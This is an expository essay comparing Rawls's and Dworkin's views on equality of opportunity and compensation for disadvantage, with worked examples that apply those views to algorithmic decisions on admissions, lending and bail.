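# Rawls and Dworkin on equality of opportunity and compensation for disadvantage, and what they imply for automated decisions

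## The question: who is owed what when people start out unequal

John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, two American philosophers of the late twentieth century, each developed a theory of what a just society owes to people who start life worse off. Some people start behind because of their family, class or schooling, and others because they have a disability or little talent that anyone will pay for. The two theories have much in common but conflict on some important points. Over the past decade or so, researchers have drawn on both to argue about when a computer program's decisions on jobs, loans or bail are fair.

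Rawls (1921–2002) taught at Harvard and published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. He asked which principles should govern a society's main institutions taken together, which he called the basic structure. He argued that opportunity must be fair and that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst off.

Dworkin (1931–2013), a philosopher of law who taught at Oxford and New York University, held that a government must show equal concern for everyone it governs. In 1981 he argued that this calls for equal shares of resources, with something like insurance against bad luck people did not choose. Neither Rawls nor Dworkin wanted everyone to end up with the same amount. According to Gideon Elford's *Equality of Opportunity*, Dworkin thought that goal had no merit at all.

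### A contest open to all

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, a collection that reprints his 1962 essay on the idea of equality. Williams imagines a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who need great physical strength. Until now, a few wealthy families have supplied all the recruits. Reformers open recruitment to anyone through a competition that selects the strongest. The wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors, because everyone else is too poor to eat properly and grows up weaker. The reformers complain that nothing has really changed. The wealthy reply that the poor now have their opportunity. "We exclude people for being weak," they might say, and it is bad luck that the poor are also weak.

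What the reformers achieved is *formal equality of opportunity*: positions are open to all and go to the best qualified, however they acquired their qualifications. The new competition meets that standard in full. It is a real standard, too. It forbids hereditary castes and nepotism, and it forbids turning away a strong candidate because of her race. Its old slogan was "careers open to talents", and it went with the fight against the privileges of guilds. But it is compatible with a great deal. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* offers the case of a communist state that reserves its privileges for party members and picks the members by competitive examination. If the examination finds the best qualified and the party admits them, formal equality of opportunity holds. (Usage varies. Elford calls the best-qualified rule "meritocratic" and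 keeps "formal" for weaker requirements, such as the absence of legal bars.)

Williams thought most people would find the wealthy families' reply feeble, even cynical. Everyone in this society can see that the poor lose because poverty leaves them undernourished and therefore weak. Williams also supposes that the society could distribute its wealth differently. It is then wrong to call the handicap "bad luck", since people understand it and could remove it. So he proposed a stricter test, under which a system falls short of equality of opportunity if one section of society does disproportionately badly in it because of a disadvantage that further reform could remove.

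Williams had in mind the examination that English children then sat at eleven for places at selective grammar schools. The higher a child's social class, the better the chance of passing. If Smith comes from a comfortable home and Jones from a poor one, an examiner who marks both papers by the same criteria is comparing Smith plus good conditions with Jones plus bad ones. Williams proposed treating those conditions, where they could be remedied, as part of what society has done to the two children and not as part of who they are.

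Feeding everyone might not be enough to equalize opportunity. Elford extends Williams's story to a society where every child eats well, but only the schools of the rich teach agility and swordsmanship. When the society adds those lessons to all schools, wealthy parents hire private sword tutors at prices nobody else can pay. Each reform gives more children a real chance to compete, but wealthy parents can still buy an advantage.

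### Social and natural disadvantage

Hunger, a bad school and a family without money are *social* disadvantages, because they come from a child's position in society and from how institutions treat people in that position. A disability or a lack of marketable talent is a *natural* disadvantage. Suppose the reformers succeed, and every child eats and trains equally well. Some children will still grow up slight or blind, and they will not become warriors. Does the society owe them anything?

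Elford notes that people do not normally say someone lacks the opportunity to become a professional athlete just because her body is not up to it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested calling what she lacks "access" instead. But natural and social disadvantages are hard to separate. For example, a poor mother's hunger during pregnancy can affect the talents her child is born with.

Williams tested the same border with a science fiction example in which some children do worse at school because of a genetic difference in the brain, and surgeons can correct it, but only the wealthy can afford the operation. The disadvantage is natural in origin but curable, so by Williams's own test the poorer children would seem to lack equal opportunity. If people could control everything about a person, this reasoning would make equality of opportunity the same as absolute equality. A theory of justice needs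 a stopping point before that, which Williams did not give. Much of the disagreement between Rawls and Dworkin is about disadvantages that nobody can cure.

### Three ways to respond

A society whose members start out unequal can ignore the disadvantage and judge everyone by one rule. It can correct for the disadvantage inside the contest, by changing how the judges interpret the results. Or it can compensate outside the contest, through schooling, taxes and transfers, without changing the judging. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, sorts views of equal opportunity in nearly the same way, into narrow, middle and broad.

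The case for ignoring disadvantage is stronger than the warrior story suggests. The college or firm choosing among applicants usually did not cause the inequality between them. An applicant who is better qualified today also has a complaint if the place goes to someone who would have been better qualified had life gone differently. And hiring able people benefits others too, by putting their abilities to use. Ignoring disadvantage becomes a problem when the qualifications result from an earlier unfairness, as the warriors' muscles did.

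An admissions officer can correct for disadvantage within the competition itself by judging an applicant's grades relative to the school she attended. A Texas law does roughly this. In its basic form, it guarantees a place at a state-funded university to anyone who graduates in the top tenth of a high school class, so a pupil at a poor school competes with her classmates rather than with pupils at a rich school. The college bears the burden of this correction or passes it on to other applicants. Nobody has a good rule for how far to go. Taken to its logical end, the approach would have a bank make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it but could have in a more just world.

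Compensating people outside the contest requires government to do the work and taxpayers to pay for it, and the work never ends. Equal funding for schools in rich and poor districts is the usual example. The textbook's broad view, that people of equal ability and ambition should have equal prospects, calls for about that much. Taxes and transfers can go further, because they can also help people who wouldn't win the contest with any amount of schooling. For someone with a severe disability, money for care may matter more than a fair chance to become a warrior.

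A society can combine these responses, and how far it has pursued one affects the case for another. Some philosophers hold that picking the best qualified is right only once everybody has had an equal chance to become qualified. The economist John Roemer asks when the competition starts. A college may reasonably think that its applicants' childhoods were not a fair competition, and so discount some of the differences between applicants. A firm filling a senior post may think that its candidates' twenty years of work were a fair competition, and so take their records at face value. A rejected applicant can dispute either judgement.

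### From past records to a decision

The same choices arise when a computer program does the judging. Suppose a college wants software to help choose its students.

1. The college gathers records of past students: their school grades and test scores, and how they did after they arrived.
2. It picks an outcome to predict. "Will do well here" is too vague, so the college settles for something in its files, such as the grade average at the end of the first year. Say that an average of 3.0 or more, on the American four-point scale, counts as success.
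3. A learning algorithm fits a formula to the records. For each new applicant the formula yields a score, an estimate of the probability that someone with that record will succeed.
4. The college sets a threshold.
5. It admits the applicants above the threshold and rejects the others, or an official decides with the score in hand.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this way of deciding "predictive optimization" and identify 47 examples, including programs that inform decisions about bail, hiring and loans. A score in such a system describes a group better than any one person in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, a prediction of 0.7 can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it turn out as predicted, even though three do not.

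The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be an applicant's score, *a* the cost of admitting someone who then fails, and *b* the cost of rejecting someone who would have succeeded. Admitting the applicant carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and rejecting her an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Admission is the better bet when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the case that *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, works through. If admitting a student who fails is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. The records of past students do not contain *a* and *b*. Somebody has to choose them, and a rejected applicant might well choose differently from a dean. (A college with a fixed number of places may have less freedom here, since its threshold falls wherever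 the places run out.)

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. If 80 of every 100 past students from well-funded schools reached a 3.0 average, and 60 of every 100 from badly funded schools did, the base rates are 80 and 60 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe the harm done by wrong base rates in the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial detention decisions. In some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data the tool is based on. The thresholds are therefore badly wrong, and courts detain too many people.

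Even a correct base rate comes without an explanation. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest treating unequal base rates as a rough sign of unequal life chances. That fits the warrior society, where hardly any poor entrant passes the strength test. (Unequal base rates are also the reason why several statistical measures of fairness, which researchers proposed between 2011 and 2017, conflict with one another.)

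Arif Khan and her co-authors also argue that the SAT, the American college admissions test, overstates the promise of students who can pay for preparation and understates the promise of those who cannot. Their evidence is a gap in mathematics scores between racial groups, which is not enough to establish this. The test may misread students who would do as well at college as anybody else, in which case a more accurate test would fix the problem. Or it may correctly detect that worse schools left some students worse prepared. A more accurate test would not fix that, because the SAT would already be accurate, as the warriors' strength test was.

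### Choosing what to predict

When a college chooses which outcome to predict, it decides what counts as merit, even though the choice looks technical. If it predicts first-year grades, merit means good marks soon after arrival. If it predicted graduation within six years, slow starters would have a better chance of admission. If it predicted who would gain most from a place, the list of admitted students might be different again.

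Williams made the general point about schools, arguing that people who disagree about which merits should earn a place also disagree about what the education is for. A defender of England's expensive private schools could say that they exist to keep up a tradition of leadership, and then having parents who attended one begins to look like a qualification. Williams thought there were limits, since education can rationally serve only so many purposes. *Relative notions of fairness* gives institutions more freedom, because it treats merit as whatever helps an institution reach its own goals. In the chapter's own example, a firm could set out to hire people who will accept low pay, predict exactly that, and treat equally compliant applicants alike. It would be odd to call the result equality of opportunity.

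Hiring routinely raises a milder form of the problem. To automate hiring, designers have to define a "good employee". *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, argues that no such definition is neutral, because it depends on the values and temperament the employer happens to like.

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the aim. The health company Optum developed a program, ImpactPro, to identify patients with high medical needs for a special care programme. It did this by predicting what each patient would cost. Wang and colleagues point out that people with poor access to doctors cost less than equally sick people with good access, so the prediction understates their need. Williams wrote in 1962 that the proper ground for treatment is illness, and that a society in which the rich ill receive treatment and the poor ill do not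 is in an irrational state. Using cost to measure illness builds that unequal access into the decision about who needs care.

The designer of an admissions program has taken a position on disadvantage by the time the program runs, even if only by making no adjustment for it. Rawls wrote about the institutions of a whole society and said little about any single admissions office. Dworkin wrote about both, at a time when people still read the applications. Do their theories support one rule for everyone, correction inside the contest, or compensation outside it? And does either theory tell the designer what to do?

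## Rawls, 1971: fair opportunity and the position of the least advantaged

Williams's reformers opened the warrior class to everybody, but the same families went on supplying the warriors. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, calls a society run this way a "system of natural liberty". It has equal basic liberties, a more or less free market, and posts open to anyone with the ability and drive to win them. Nobody tries to even out the conditions in which children grow up, and whatever distribution of income results counts as fair. Rawls argues that a person who sees what is wrong with this arrangement will have trouble settling for any of the usual partial remedies.

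### From natural liberty to democratic equality

Defenders of natural liberty can point to its efficiency. Rawls uses the economists' definition, under which an arrangement is efficient when no change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In theory, a competitive market produces an efficient arrangement. But many arrangements are efficient in this sense, and some are terrible. Serfdom, for example, is efficient if every way of freeing the serfs would make the landowners poorer.

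Which efficient arrangement a market reaches depends on what people bring to it, such as inherited money or talents that good schools have developed. What they bring depends in turn on generations of luck, including who had rich parents, whose abilities went to waste, and who fell ill. Under natural liberty, all of that determines people's incomes. Rawls calls such influences "arbitrary from a moral point of view", since a landowner's son, for example, did nothing to deserve his parentage.

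"Liberal equality" keeps the market and open posts and adds fair equality of opportunity, so that children with the same talent and drive have the same prospects whatever their class. If it worked perfectly, it would cancel the effects of the social lottery, the chance of being born to a lawyer rather than a cleaner. Income would then depend on talent, which is also a matter of chance, the natural lottery. Children do no more to deserve their talents than to deserve their parents' class, and Rawls sees no more reason to let talent determine incomes than to let class do so.

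This is why he calls liberal equality unstable. If someone objects to inherited privilege because the child did not earn it, the same reason applies to inherited ability. Rawls uses "natural aristocracy" for a society that keeps posts legally open but otherwise leaves class advantages alone, and lets the gifted profit only in ways that help the poor. Anyone who accepts that limit because gifts are a matter of luck should also be bothered by the luck of having rich parents. Only "democratic equality" addresses both the luck of social class and the luck of natural ability.

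| | Inequalities need only be efficient | Inequalities must benefit the least advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts legally open to all | Natural liberty | Natural aristocracy |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Liberal equality | Democratic equality |

The charge of instability works only against liberals who object to class privilege because it is a matter of luck. Taylor (2004), in *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity*, mentions a different ground for objecting, that class inequality is worse than natural inequality because it looks more like the product of human action, or even of design. A liberal who objects on that ground is not committed to any view about talent. Rawls did not rest his theory on the charge, and says that these remarks are not, strictly speaking, an argument for democratic equality.

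### The original position and the two principles

Rawls's official argument is a thought experiment, the "original position", in which people choose, together and once and for all, the principles that will govern their society's main institutions. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even what they will want out of life. Each is rational, wants to do well by her own standards and takes no interest in how the others do. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, but behind the veil he has no reason to. Rawls uses this hypothetical choice to screen out arguments that would appeal only to people who already knew they would gain.

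Rawls argues that people in this position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including political rights, liberty of conscience and the integrity of the person. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged" (the difference principle) and attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

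Rawls ranks his principles in a strict order, with the basic liberties first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. He calls this order lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A society may not trade away some citizens' political rights for higher wages, and it may not give up fair opportunity to raise the incomes of the poorest. But on Taylor's reconstruction, these priorities apply only once a society is rich and settled enough for people to make real use of their liberties and opportunities. Until then it may have to put material needs first.

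### What fair opportunity requires

Take any two people with the same level of talent and ability and the same willingness to use them. Rawls holds that they should have the same prospects of success "regardless of their initial place in the ...". In symbols, for talent *t*, willingness *w* and any two social classes *c* and *c′*:

P(success | *t*, *w*, *c*) = P(success | *t*, *w*, *c′*)

The principle of fair opportunity allows any difference in prospects between the talented and the untalented. Rawls took its definition from a suggestion by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and also cites Williams's essay.

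Formal equality of opportunity concerns the moment of selection, but Rawls's principle also covers everything that came before it. Rawls wants the school system, public or private, to "even out class barriers", and he wants laws against excessive accumulations of wealth, which parents could otherwise use to improve their children's prospects, as the parents who hired sword tutors did. Taylor compiles a list of policies from Rawls's books: taxes on inheritance and gifts, limits on what people may bequeath, and subsidies for education through public schools, vouchers or loans.

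Even with all this in place, Rawls thought that society could carry out the principle only imperfectly, "at least as long as some form of the family exists". Parents affect how far a child's abilities develop and how hard she is willing to try, which the principle takes as given. Suppose two children are born with equal gifts, but only one grows up among people who expect her to go to university. By eighteen she probably has more ability and more ambition, so they no longer count as people with the same *t* and *w*. No school system can fully undo that while children live with their parents. Rawls saw this as another reason for a second principle that softens the results.

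In *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999), the American philosopher Richard Arneson presses the point about ambition with the example of a society that raises girls to think high office unladylike. Few women want it, but those who do have the same chances as men. The society therefore meets Rawls's condition, yet something is plainly wrong with it. Lindblom (2018), in *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity*, replies that Rawls took society's main institutions as his subject partly because they shape people's aims and aspirations, so fair opportunity must cover how ambitions form. This is convincing about what Rawls wanted, but less so about his wording, which compares people who are already equally willing.

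### The difference principle and the people at the bottom

Rawls measures how well off people are in primary goods, the things a rational person would want more of whatever else she wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He does not measure happiness, though two people with equal incomes may get very different satisfaction from them. He assumes that people can fit their aims to their situation, and he thinks citizens could agree on a public measure of income but not on whose life is going better. Health and intelligence are natural primary goods, which institutions influence but do not distribute.

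The difference principle requires less measurement than a principle that adds up gains and losses across different people. Once it is clear who is least advantaged, the only question is whether a change improves their position.

Identifying the least advantaged is harder. For Rawls they are people with worse family and class origins than others, natural endowments that let them fare less well, and poor luck in the course of life. He leaves disability aside by assuming that everyone's needs and capacities fall within the normal range. For practical use he offers two rough tests: one includes everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, and the other includes everyone with less than half the median. He admits that any such line is somewhat ad hoc.

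These are positions in society, and Rawls judges each by the prospects of a representative person who holds it. Where basic rights depend on sex or race, sex and race also define positions. An inequality favouring men would then be justified only if it benefited women and was acceptable from their standpoint, which he thinks seldom if ever happens.

To illustrate the principle, suppose a society has three groups of equal size and can choose among three ways of organizing its economy. The figures are lifetime incomes in arbitrary units, and income stands in for all the primary goods.

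| Scheme | Worst placed | Middle | Best placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 28 | 45 | 80 | 153 |
| 3 | 24 | 60 | 150 | 234 |

Everyone does better under scheme 2 than under scheme 1, perhaps because the prospect of 80 draws out investment and training that raise other people's incomes too. Efficiency is enough to reject scheme 1. It cannot decide between schemes 2 and 3, since a move in either direction makes somebody worse off. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, picks scheme 3. The difference principle picks scheme 2, where the worst placed have 28 and not 24. In Rawls's terms the top incomes in scheme 3 are excessive, because lowering them would help the people at the bottom. (The half-the-median test gives an odd result here. Half the median in scheme 2 is 22.5, so nobody would count as least advantaged.)

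People behind the veil who were willing to gamble would choose scheme 3 over scheme 2. With an equal chance of landing in each group, they could expect 78 on average under scheme 3 and 51 under scheme 2, and the worst-off group would get only four units less. Rawls answers that nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss merely to make the total larger, and that the parties may care little about what they could gain above a secure minimum. He denied that the argument needs an extreme fear of risk, but with these numbers it is not overwhelming. Arneson's Stanford Encyclopedia entry on equality of opportunity puts the worry more starkly, saying that the principle ranks a penny more for one person at the bottom above any gain, however large, for any number of people above.

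Rawls expected that where the better off stood to gain a great deal, there would be some way to help the worse off as well. In the example, this holds if the government can tax 5 units from the best placed in scheme 3 and give them to the worst placed. The result would be 29/60/145, which is better than scheme 2 under the difference principle. Scheme 2 is preferable only if no such transfer is possible, for example because the tax would discourage the work that produces the 150.

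### Redress

None of these schemes fully compensates the worst off for their bad luck. What Rawls calls the principle of redress would come closer. It holds that undeserved inequalities call for compensation. Since nobody deserves the social position or natural gifts she is born with, society should give more attention to people born into worse positions or with fewer gifts. It might spend more on teaching slow children than quick ones, at least in the early years. Rawls thinks any conception of justice should give this principle some weight, but he knows of nobody who has proposed it as the only principle of justice.

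Suppose a school system can afford one more teacher. Under the principle of redress, she goes to the pupils who are furthest behind. Under the difference principle, she goes wherever she will do most for the long-term prospects of the least advantaged. Often that will be the same classroom. But if teaching future engineers would do more for unskilled workers in the long run, she goes to the future engineers instead of the pupils who are furthest behind. Rawls adds that schooling also lets people enjoy their society's culture, take part in its affairs and feel secure in their own worth, which he considers at least as important as the economic return.

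The difference principle achieves some of what redress aims at without trying to even out handicaps as though everyone had to run in the same race. Rawls suggests that people regard the distribution of talents "as in some respects a common asset". The gifted may profit from their gifts only on terms that also improve the situation of those who have less. He thinks this distribution is a natural fact and not unjust in itself. Institutions are just or unjust depending on how they deal with it.

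### A richer scheme that Rawls rejects

Scheme 4 pays 30, 50 and 90. Every position pays more than it does in scheme 2, so scheme 4 is better by the standard of efficiency and by the difference principle taken alone. But its senior posts go mainly to the children of the rich. This might happen if wealthy parents were allowed to buy their children a head start, which made people try harder to become wealthy, and the extra output raised everyone's income. Because fair opportunity has priority, Rawls's theory rules out scheme 4 whatever its incomes, and still selects scheme 2.

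Some people would lose money under scheme 4 even though every post pays more. Under scheme 2, a gifted child of poor parents might have an even chance of a senior post paying 80 and otherwise get a middling one paying 45, so her expected income is 62.5. If scheme 4 cuts her chance of a senior post to one in ten, her expected income falls to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50, or 54. If it cuts her chance only to four in ten, her expected income rises to 66, but Rawls would still object. He writes that people whom a society keeps out of its posts are right to feel unjustly treated, even if they benefit from the efforts of those it lets in. Besides the pay, they miss "the realization of self" that comes from doing demanding work well.

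Rawls does allow unequal opportunity if it improves the opportunities, not just the incomes, of people who have less opportunity. Scheme 4 might be acceptable, for example, if its privileged heirs founded so many companies that poor children had a better chance of a senior post than under scheme 2.

### Arneson: the priority favours the talented

The worst placed might prefer scheme 4, which would give them 30 instead of the 28 they have under scheme 2. Under scheme 2, they give up the difference so that people with more talent, who will mostly end up richer than they are, can compete on equal terms. Arneson's 1999 paper makes this complaint: "Fairness to talent trumps fairness to the worst off". Having little talent is bad luck too, and Rawls held that the two lotteries are equally arbitrary.

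Arneson's encyclopedia entry describes a woman whose firm refuses to promote her because she is a woman. Her society leaves hiring unregulated and taxes high incomes heavily, which makes its worst-off members as well off as they can be. She has a grievance, but if the government enforced open hiring, it would harm someone whose life is already worse than hers, also through no fault of their own. Arneson suspects that people who side with the woman still half believe that the talented are entitled to the top rewards.

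Read strictly, the priority also forbids spending money on the incomes of the poor while the same money could improve fair opportunity "even by the tiniest fraction". Loi (2013) asks, about school budgets, why money should be spent on weakening the link between class and careers if leaving it alone would give the worst off more income. The legal scholar Larry Alexander argued in 1985 that the priority makes little sense on Rawls's own terms. Stanford University's *Fair Equality of Opportunity* page summarizes his argument as follows: if fair opportunity matters because it makes the least advantaged as well off as possible, it should not outrank the principle that states this aim.

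Taylor defends the priority by building on Rawls's remark about self-realization. People enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more complex. Jobs take up most of their time and energy, so access to jobs is the main route to this good, and once urgent needs are met, more consumption is no substitute for it. Taylor acknowledges that Rawls never made this last claim. Arneson's entry gives two good replies. Money and free time also help with self-realization. And if satisfying work matters so much, everybody should have a real chance of some, including people with little talent, whereas fair opportunity requires only that equally talented people have equal chances. An untalented worker in scheme 2 gets neither the senior post nor the two extra units.

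Lindblom's defence has two parts. The first borrows the philosopher Thomas Pogge's distinction between priority in designing the ideal and priority in carrying it out. A government that faces desperate poverty and a minor unfairness in access to jobs can deal with the poverty first and still accept Rawls's ideal. This answers the worry about endless spending, but it doesn't help the worst placed in the example, where the choice is between two finished designs. Lindblom grants that under the ideal itself, money that would otherwise have raised the lowest incomes can go to fair opportunity.

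The other part is better. Lindblom argues that fair opportunity protects people's standing as equal citizens and has nothing to do with rewarding talent. If only the position of the worst off mattered, we would have to accept a university's anti-Semitic admissions policy if it happened to help them. Hardly anyone would, so there must be some principle against exclusion that a small gain in income cannot outweigh. A very large gain might outweigh it. Raising the worst placed from 28 to 30 is a weak reason to reserve the senior posts for the rich, and raising them from 28 to 60 would be a much stronger one, but strict priority treats the two cases alike. Rawls himself came to doubt strict priority. "At present I do not know what is best here," he wrote in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001).

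### Nozick: talents and earnings belong to their holders

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, rejected both halves of the second principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, each adult fully owns herself. She can acquire other things by taking what nobody owns, or by gift or exchange, and may then use them as she likes without violating other people's rights through force, theft or fraud. Suppose patients freely pay a surgeon enough to bring her to 150, as in scheme 3. For Nozick, the money is hers, and a government that taxes her down to 80 to help the worst off is taking her property.

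Fair opportunity goes the same way. A factory owner may let the building stand empty or hire whomever she pleases, so no applicant has a right to equal consideration. As Arneson's entry points out, even formal equality of opportunity disappears. A landowner may refuse to hire people because of their religion or race, and others may criticize him but not stop him. (The view does condemn laws that keep black workers out of skilled jobs, because they block voluntary agreements.)

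Rawls's phrase about a common asset invites the objection because it can sound as if society owned the surgeon's hands. In the revised edition of his book, Rawls answers that people do have a right to their natural assets, which the first principle protects as part of the integrity of the person. They share the benefit of having different talents that complement one another. The surgeon is also entitled to whatever she earns under the rules of a fair system, but she has no right to rules that let surgeons earn 150. Rawls's list of basic liberties excludes unrestricted freedom of contract and private ownership of the means of production.

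Nozick holds that people can own things before any government exists, and that every government must respect that ownership. Rawls holds that claims to income arise under public rules, and that those rules are what need justifying. Rawls's view is easier to accept for large modern incomes, which nobody could earn without courts, companies and customers, than for a woman who grows vegetables on her own plot and eats them. The top incomes in scheme 3 have little in common with her vegetables. Treating the two alike would also mean allowing the landowner to turn away workers because of their race, which is a strong reason against doing so.

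### Why the principles apply to institutions

Both principles apply to the basic structure because its effects are deep and begin at birth. In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson describes Rawls as distinguishing deep inequalities, which are present from the start, from shallow ones, which arise later through processes that people's own choices influence. Rawls's principles regulate the deep inequalities. Once institutions satisfy these principles, Rawls accepts further inequalities that result from voluntary choices.

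Rawls uses gambling to explain his view of fair distribution. If several people make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the distribution of cash at the end is fair, whatever it is. There is no separate standard for who ought to have won. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, because the defendant should be convicted only if he did it, and a properly conducted trial can still reach the wrong result. Rawls wants the distribution of income to work like the bets, so that society sets up fair institutions and then accepts the results, within limits. Fair opportunity makes the process fair, and without it distribution "could not be left to take care of itself". The practical advantage is that no official has to follow everybody's changing circumstances and check whether each transaction is just.

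The difference principle therefore does not determine what a hospital should pay a particular nurse, or require a dean to admit the poorest applicant. Rawls says that neither principle covers the distribution of particular goods to individuals "who may be identified by their proper names", and warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to the design of a society. A person's own loss from a policy is also not enough to overturn it. Workers in a protected industry may lose from free trade, but Rawls thinks free trade is justified if it is best from the standpoint of equal citizens or of the least advantaged, with general arrangements to ease the losses.

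Rawls chooses to compensate for disadvantage outside the competition for positions, through schools and inheritance taxes beforehand and pay structures and transfers afterwards. Selectors can still choose the best-qualified applicants, but they can call the results fair only if the rest of society has these institutions in place. Rawls says little about what a college dean should do in a society that lacks them. Scholars disagree about whether his principles can guide a single admissions office or lending system at all.

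## Dworkin in the 1970s: equal treatment and treatment as an equal

Dworkin wrote about admissions decisions at individual schools. His essay "The DeFunis Case", published in The New York Review of Books in February 1976, compares two men whom law schools rejected. Texas allowed only white students at its state university's law school, so the school rejected Sweatt, who was black. In 1950 the US Supreme Court ruled for Sweatt under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. The University of Washington's law school later rejected DeFunis, who was white and Jewish, and he invoked the same amendment.

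Washington combined each applicant's college grades and test scores into a predicted average, and rejected most applicants whose average fell below a cutoff. It exempted black, Filipino, Mexican American and American Indian applicants from the cutoff, and a special committee read all their files. Most of the minority applicants it accepted that year had averages below the cutoff. The school conceded that it would certainly have accepted any minority applicant with DeFunis's average.

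The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it, because a lower court had ordered the school to admit DeFunis and he was going to graduate anyway. Many lawyers thought that he and Sweatt should both win or both lose, since each had lost a place because of his race. Dworkin thought Sweatt was right and DeFunis was wrong, and he needed a principle that would explain both conclusions.

### Two rights to equality

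The *right to equal treatment* is a right to the same share of some opportunity, resource or burden as everyone else. Voting is the standard case, since each citizen gets one vote even if another arrangement would serve the general welfare better. The *right to treatment as an equal* is a right to the same concern and respect as everyone else when someone decides who gets what.

Dworkin imagines a parent with two sick children and one dose of medicine. The disease is killing one child and making the other uncomfortable. Flipping a coin would give them the same chance but would not show equal concern. He concludes that treatment as an equal is the basic right, and that equal treatment follows from it only in some circumstances. It may follow for elementary schooling, because a child who gets none is unlikely to lead a useful life, but it does not follow for places at law school.

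Michael Winger, a lawyer whose letter appeared in The New York Review of Books that July, objected that giving medicine to the sicker child is merely rational and has nothing to do with equality. Dworkin answered that a parent who loved one child much more could rationally give the dose to the favourite, even if he needed it less, but would not be treating the children as equals. This seems right, and it also helps answer the philosopher Norman Bowie (1977), who reviewed *Taking Rights Seriously*, the book in which Dworkin reprinted the essay. Bowie called the ranking of the two rights "a hopeless muddle" and said Dworkin gave no argument for it. The coin flip is a short argument for it, because hardly anybody thinks the parent should flip the coin when equal shares and equal concern conflict.

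### Why DeFunis loses

DeFunis had no right to a place, since the state did not have to run a law school. He also had no right to be judged by intelligence alone. Law schools favour clever applicants because the public is probably better off with clever lawyers, not because they owe clever people a reward. They sometimes prefer a hard worker to someone brighter and lazier. Washington also preferred veterans who had been at the school before going to war, and DeFunis did not complain about that.

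He did have a right to have the school take his interests as seriously as anyone else's when it chose its standards. But every standard hurts somebody, so Dworkin lets a school use one if it can reasonably expect the community to gain more than it loses, and if no policy without a comparable disadvantage would produce roughly the same gain.

A law school would fail the second condition if it picked a few middle-class students by lot and charged them double to pay for scholarships for poor students. Its aim would be equality, but it would wrong the students it picked, because it could raise the same money by spreading the cost over everyone able to pay. Dworkin thought Washington had no such alternative. DeFunis lost out, rather than some other white applicant, because of the academic standards he approved of.

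The gains Dworkin had in mind were better legal services for black communities, better classroom discussion and a smaller gap in wealth and power between races. He admitted that nobody knew whether they would come about. Glen Bell, a Canadian lawyer, wrote that people who defend unequal treatment should have to prove their case. Dworkin replied that every admissions policy treats applicants unequally, including one based on test scores alone, so the demand favours neither side. He thought a school should adopt a preference only if it believes, on the balance of probabilities, that the preference will work.

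### External preferences

Texas could have used the same argument. An admissions committee with no prejudice of its own might have noticed that corporate law firms would not hire black lawyers, because their clients would leave, and that alumni would stop giving money if the school admitted a black student. Excluding Sweatt might then have produced more gain than loss. Dworkin recalls that President Lowell of Harvard defended a quota limiting Jewish students on similar grounds, saying that other students were more likely to become leaders.

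To block this argument, Dworkin separates two arguments that a policy makes a community better off: the utilitarian argument that it satisfies more of people's preferences overall, and what he calls the ideal argument that it makes the community more just, whatever people prefer. Texas could not say that segregation made the community more just, so it had to rely on preferences. Some preferences are *personal*, about what a person wants for herself, and others are *external*, about what she wants other people to get.

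Dworkin's example is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Suppose 45 residents want to go to the theatre, 40 want to swim, and 15 would use neither but think the theatre immoral. If all the preferences are equally strong, the theatre wins 45 to 40 when only personal preferences count. When the other 15 residents' preferences are counted too, the pool wins 55 to 45, and the theatregoers lose because some of their neighbours disapprove of them.

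In Texas, prejudice affected nearly all the relevant preferences. Even a white student's wish for white classmates, which looks personal, usually came from contempt for black people. Any utilitarian case for segregation therefore counted that contempt as a reason to exclude Sweatt, which violated his right to treatment as an equal. Even an unprejudiced committee pursuing a respectable goal, such as making the state richer, would have violated that right. By contrast, Washington could argue that a more equal society is a better one, and some of its utilitarian arguments did not need external preferences either.

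Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in May 1977, the philosopher Marshall Cohen agreed with Dworkin about DeFunis but found the argument about Sweatt the book's least persuasive. If able-bodied voters, out of sympathy, help pass a bill that spends more on disabled people than justice requires, they act on external preferences, yet it is hard to believe that they wrong the voters who lose. And if white Texans wanted segregation purely because it improved their own chances, their preferences would be personal, but segregation would still be wrong. DeBell (2006), in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, adds that personal and external preferences are often impossible to separate. A football fan who wants to be part of a big crowd has a preference about both himself and other people.

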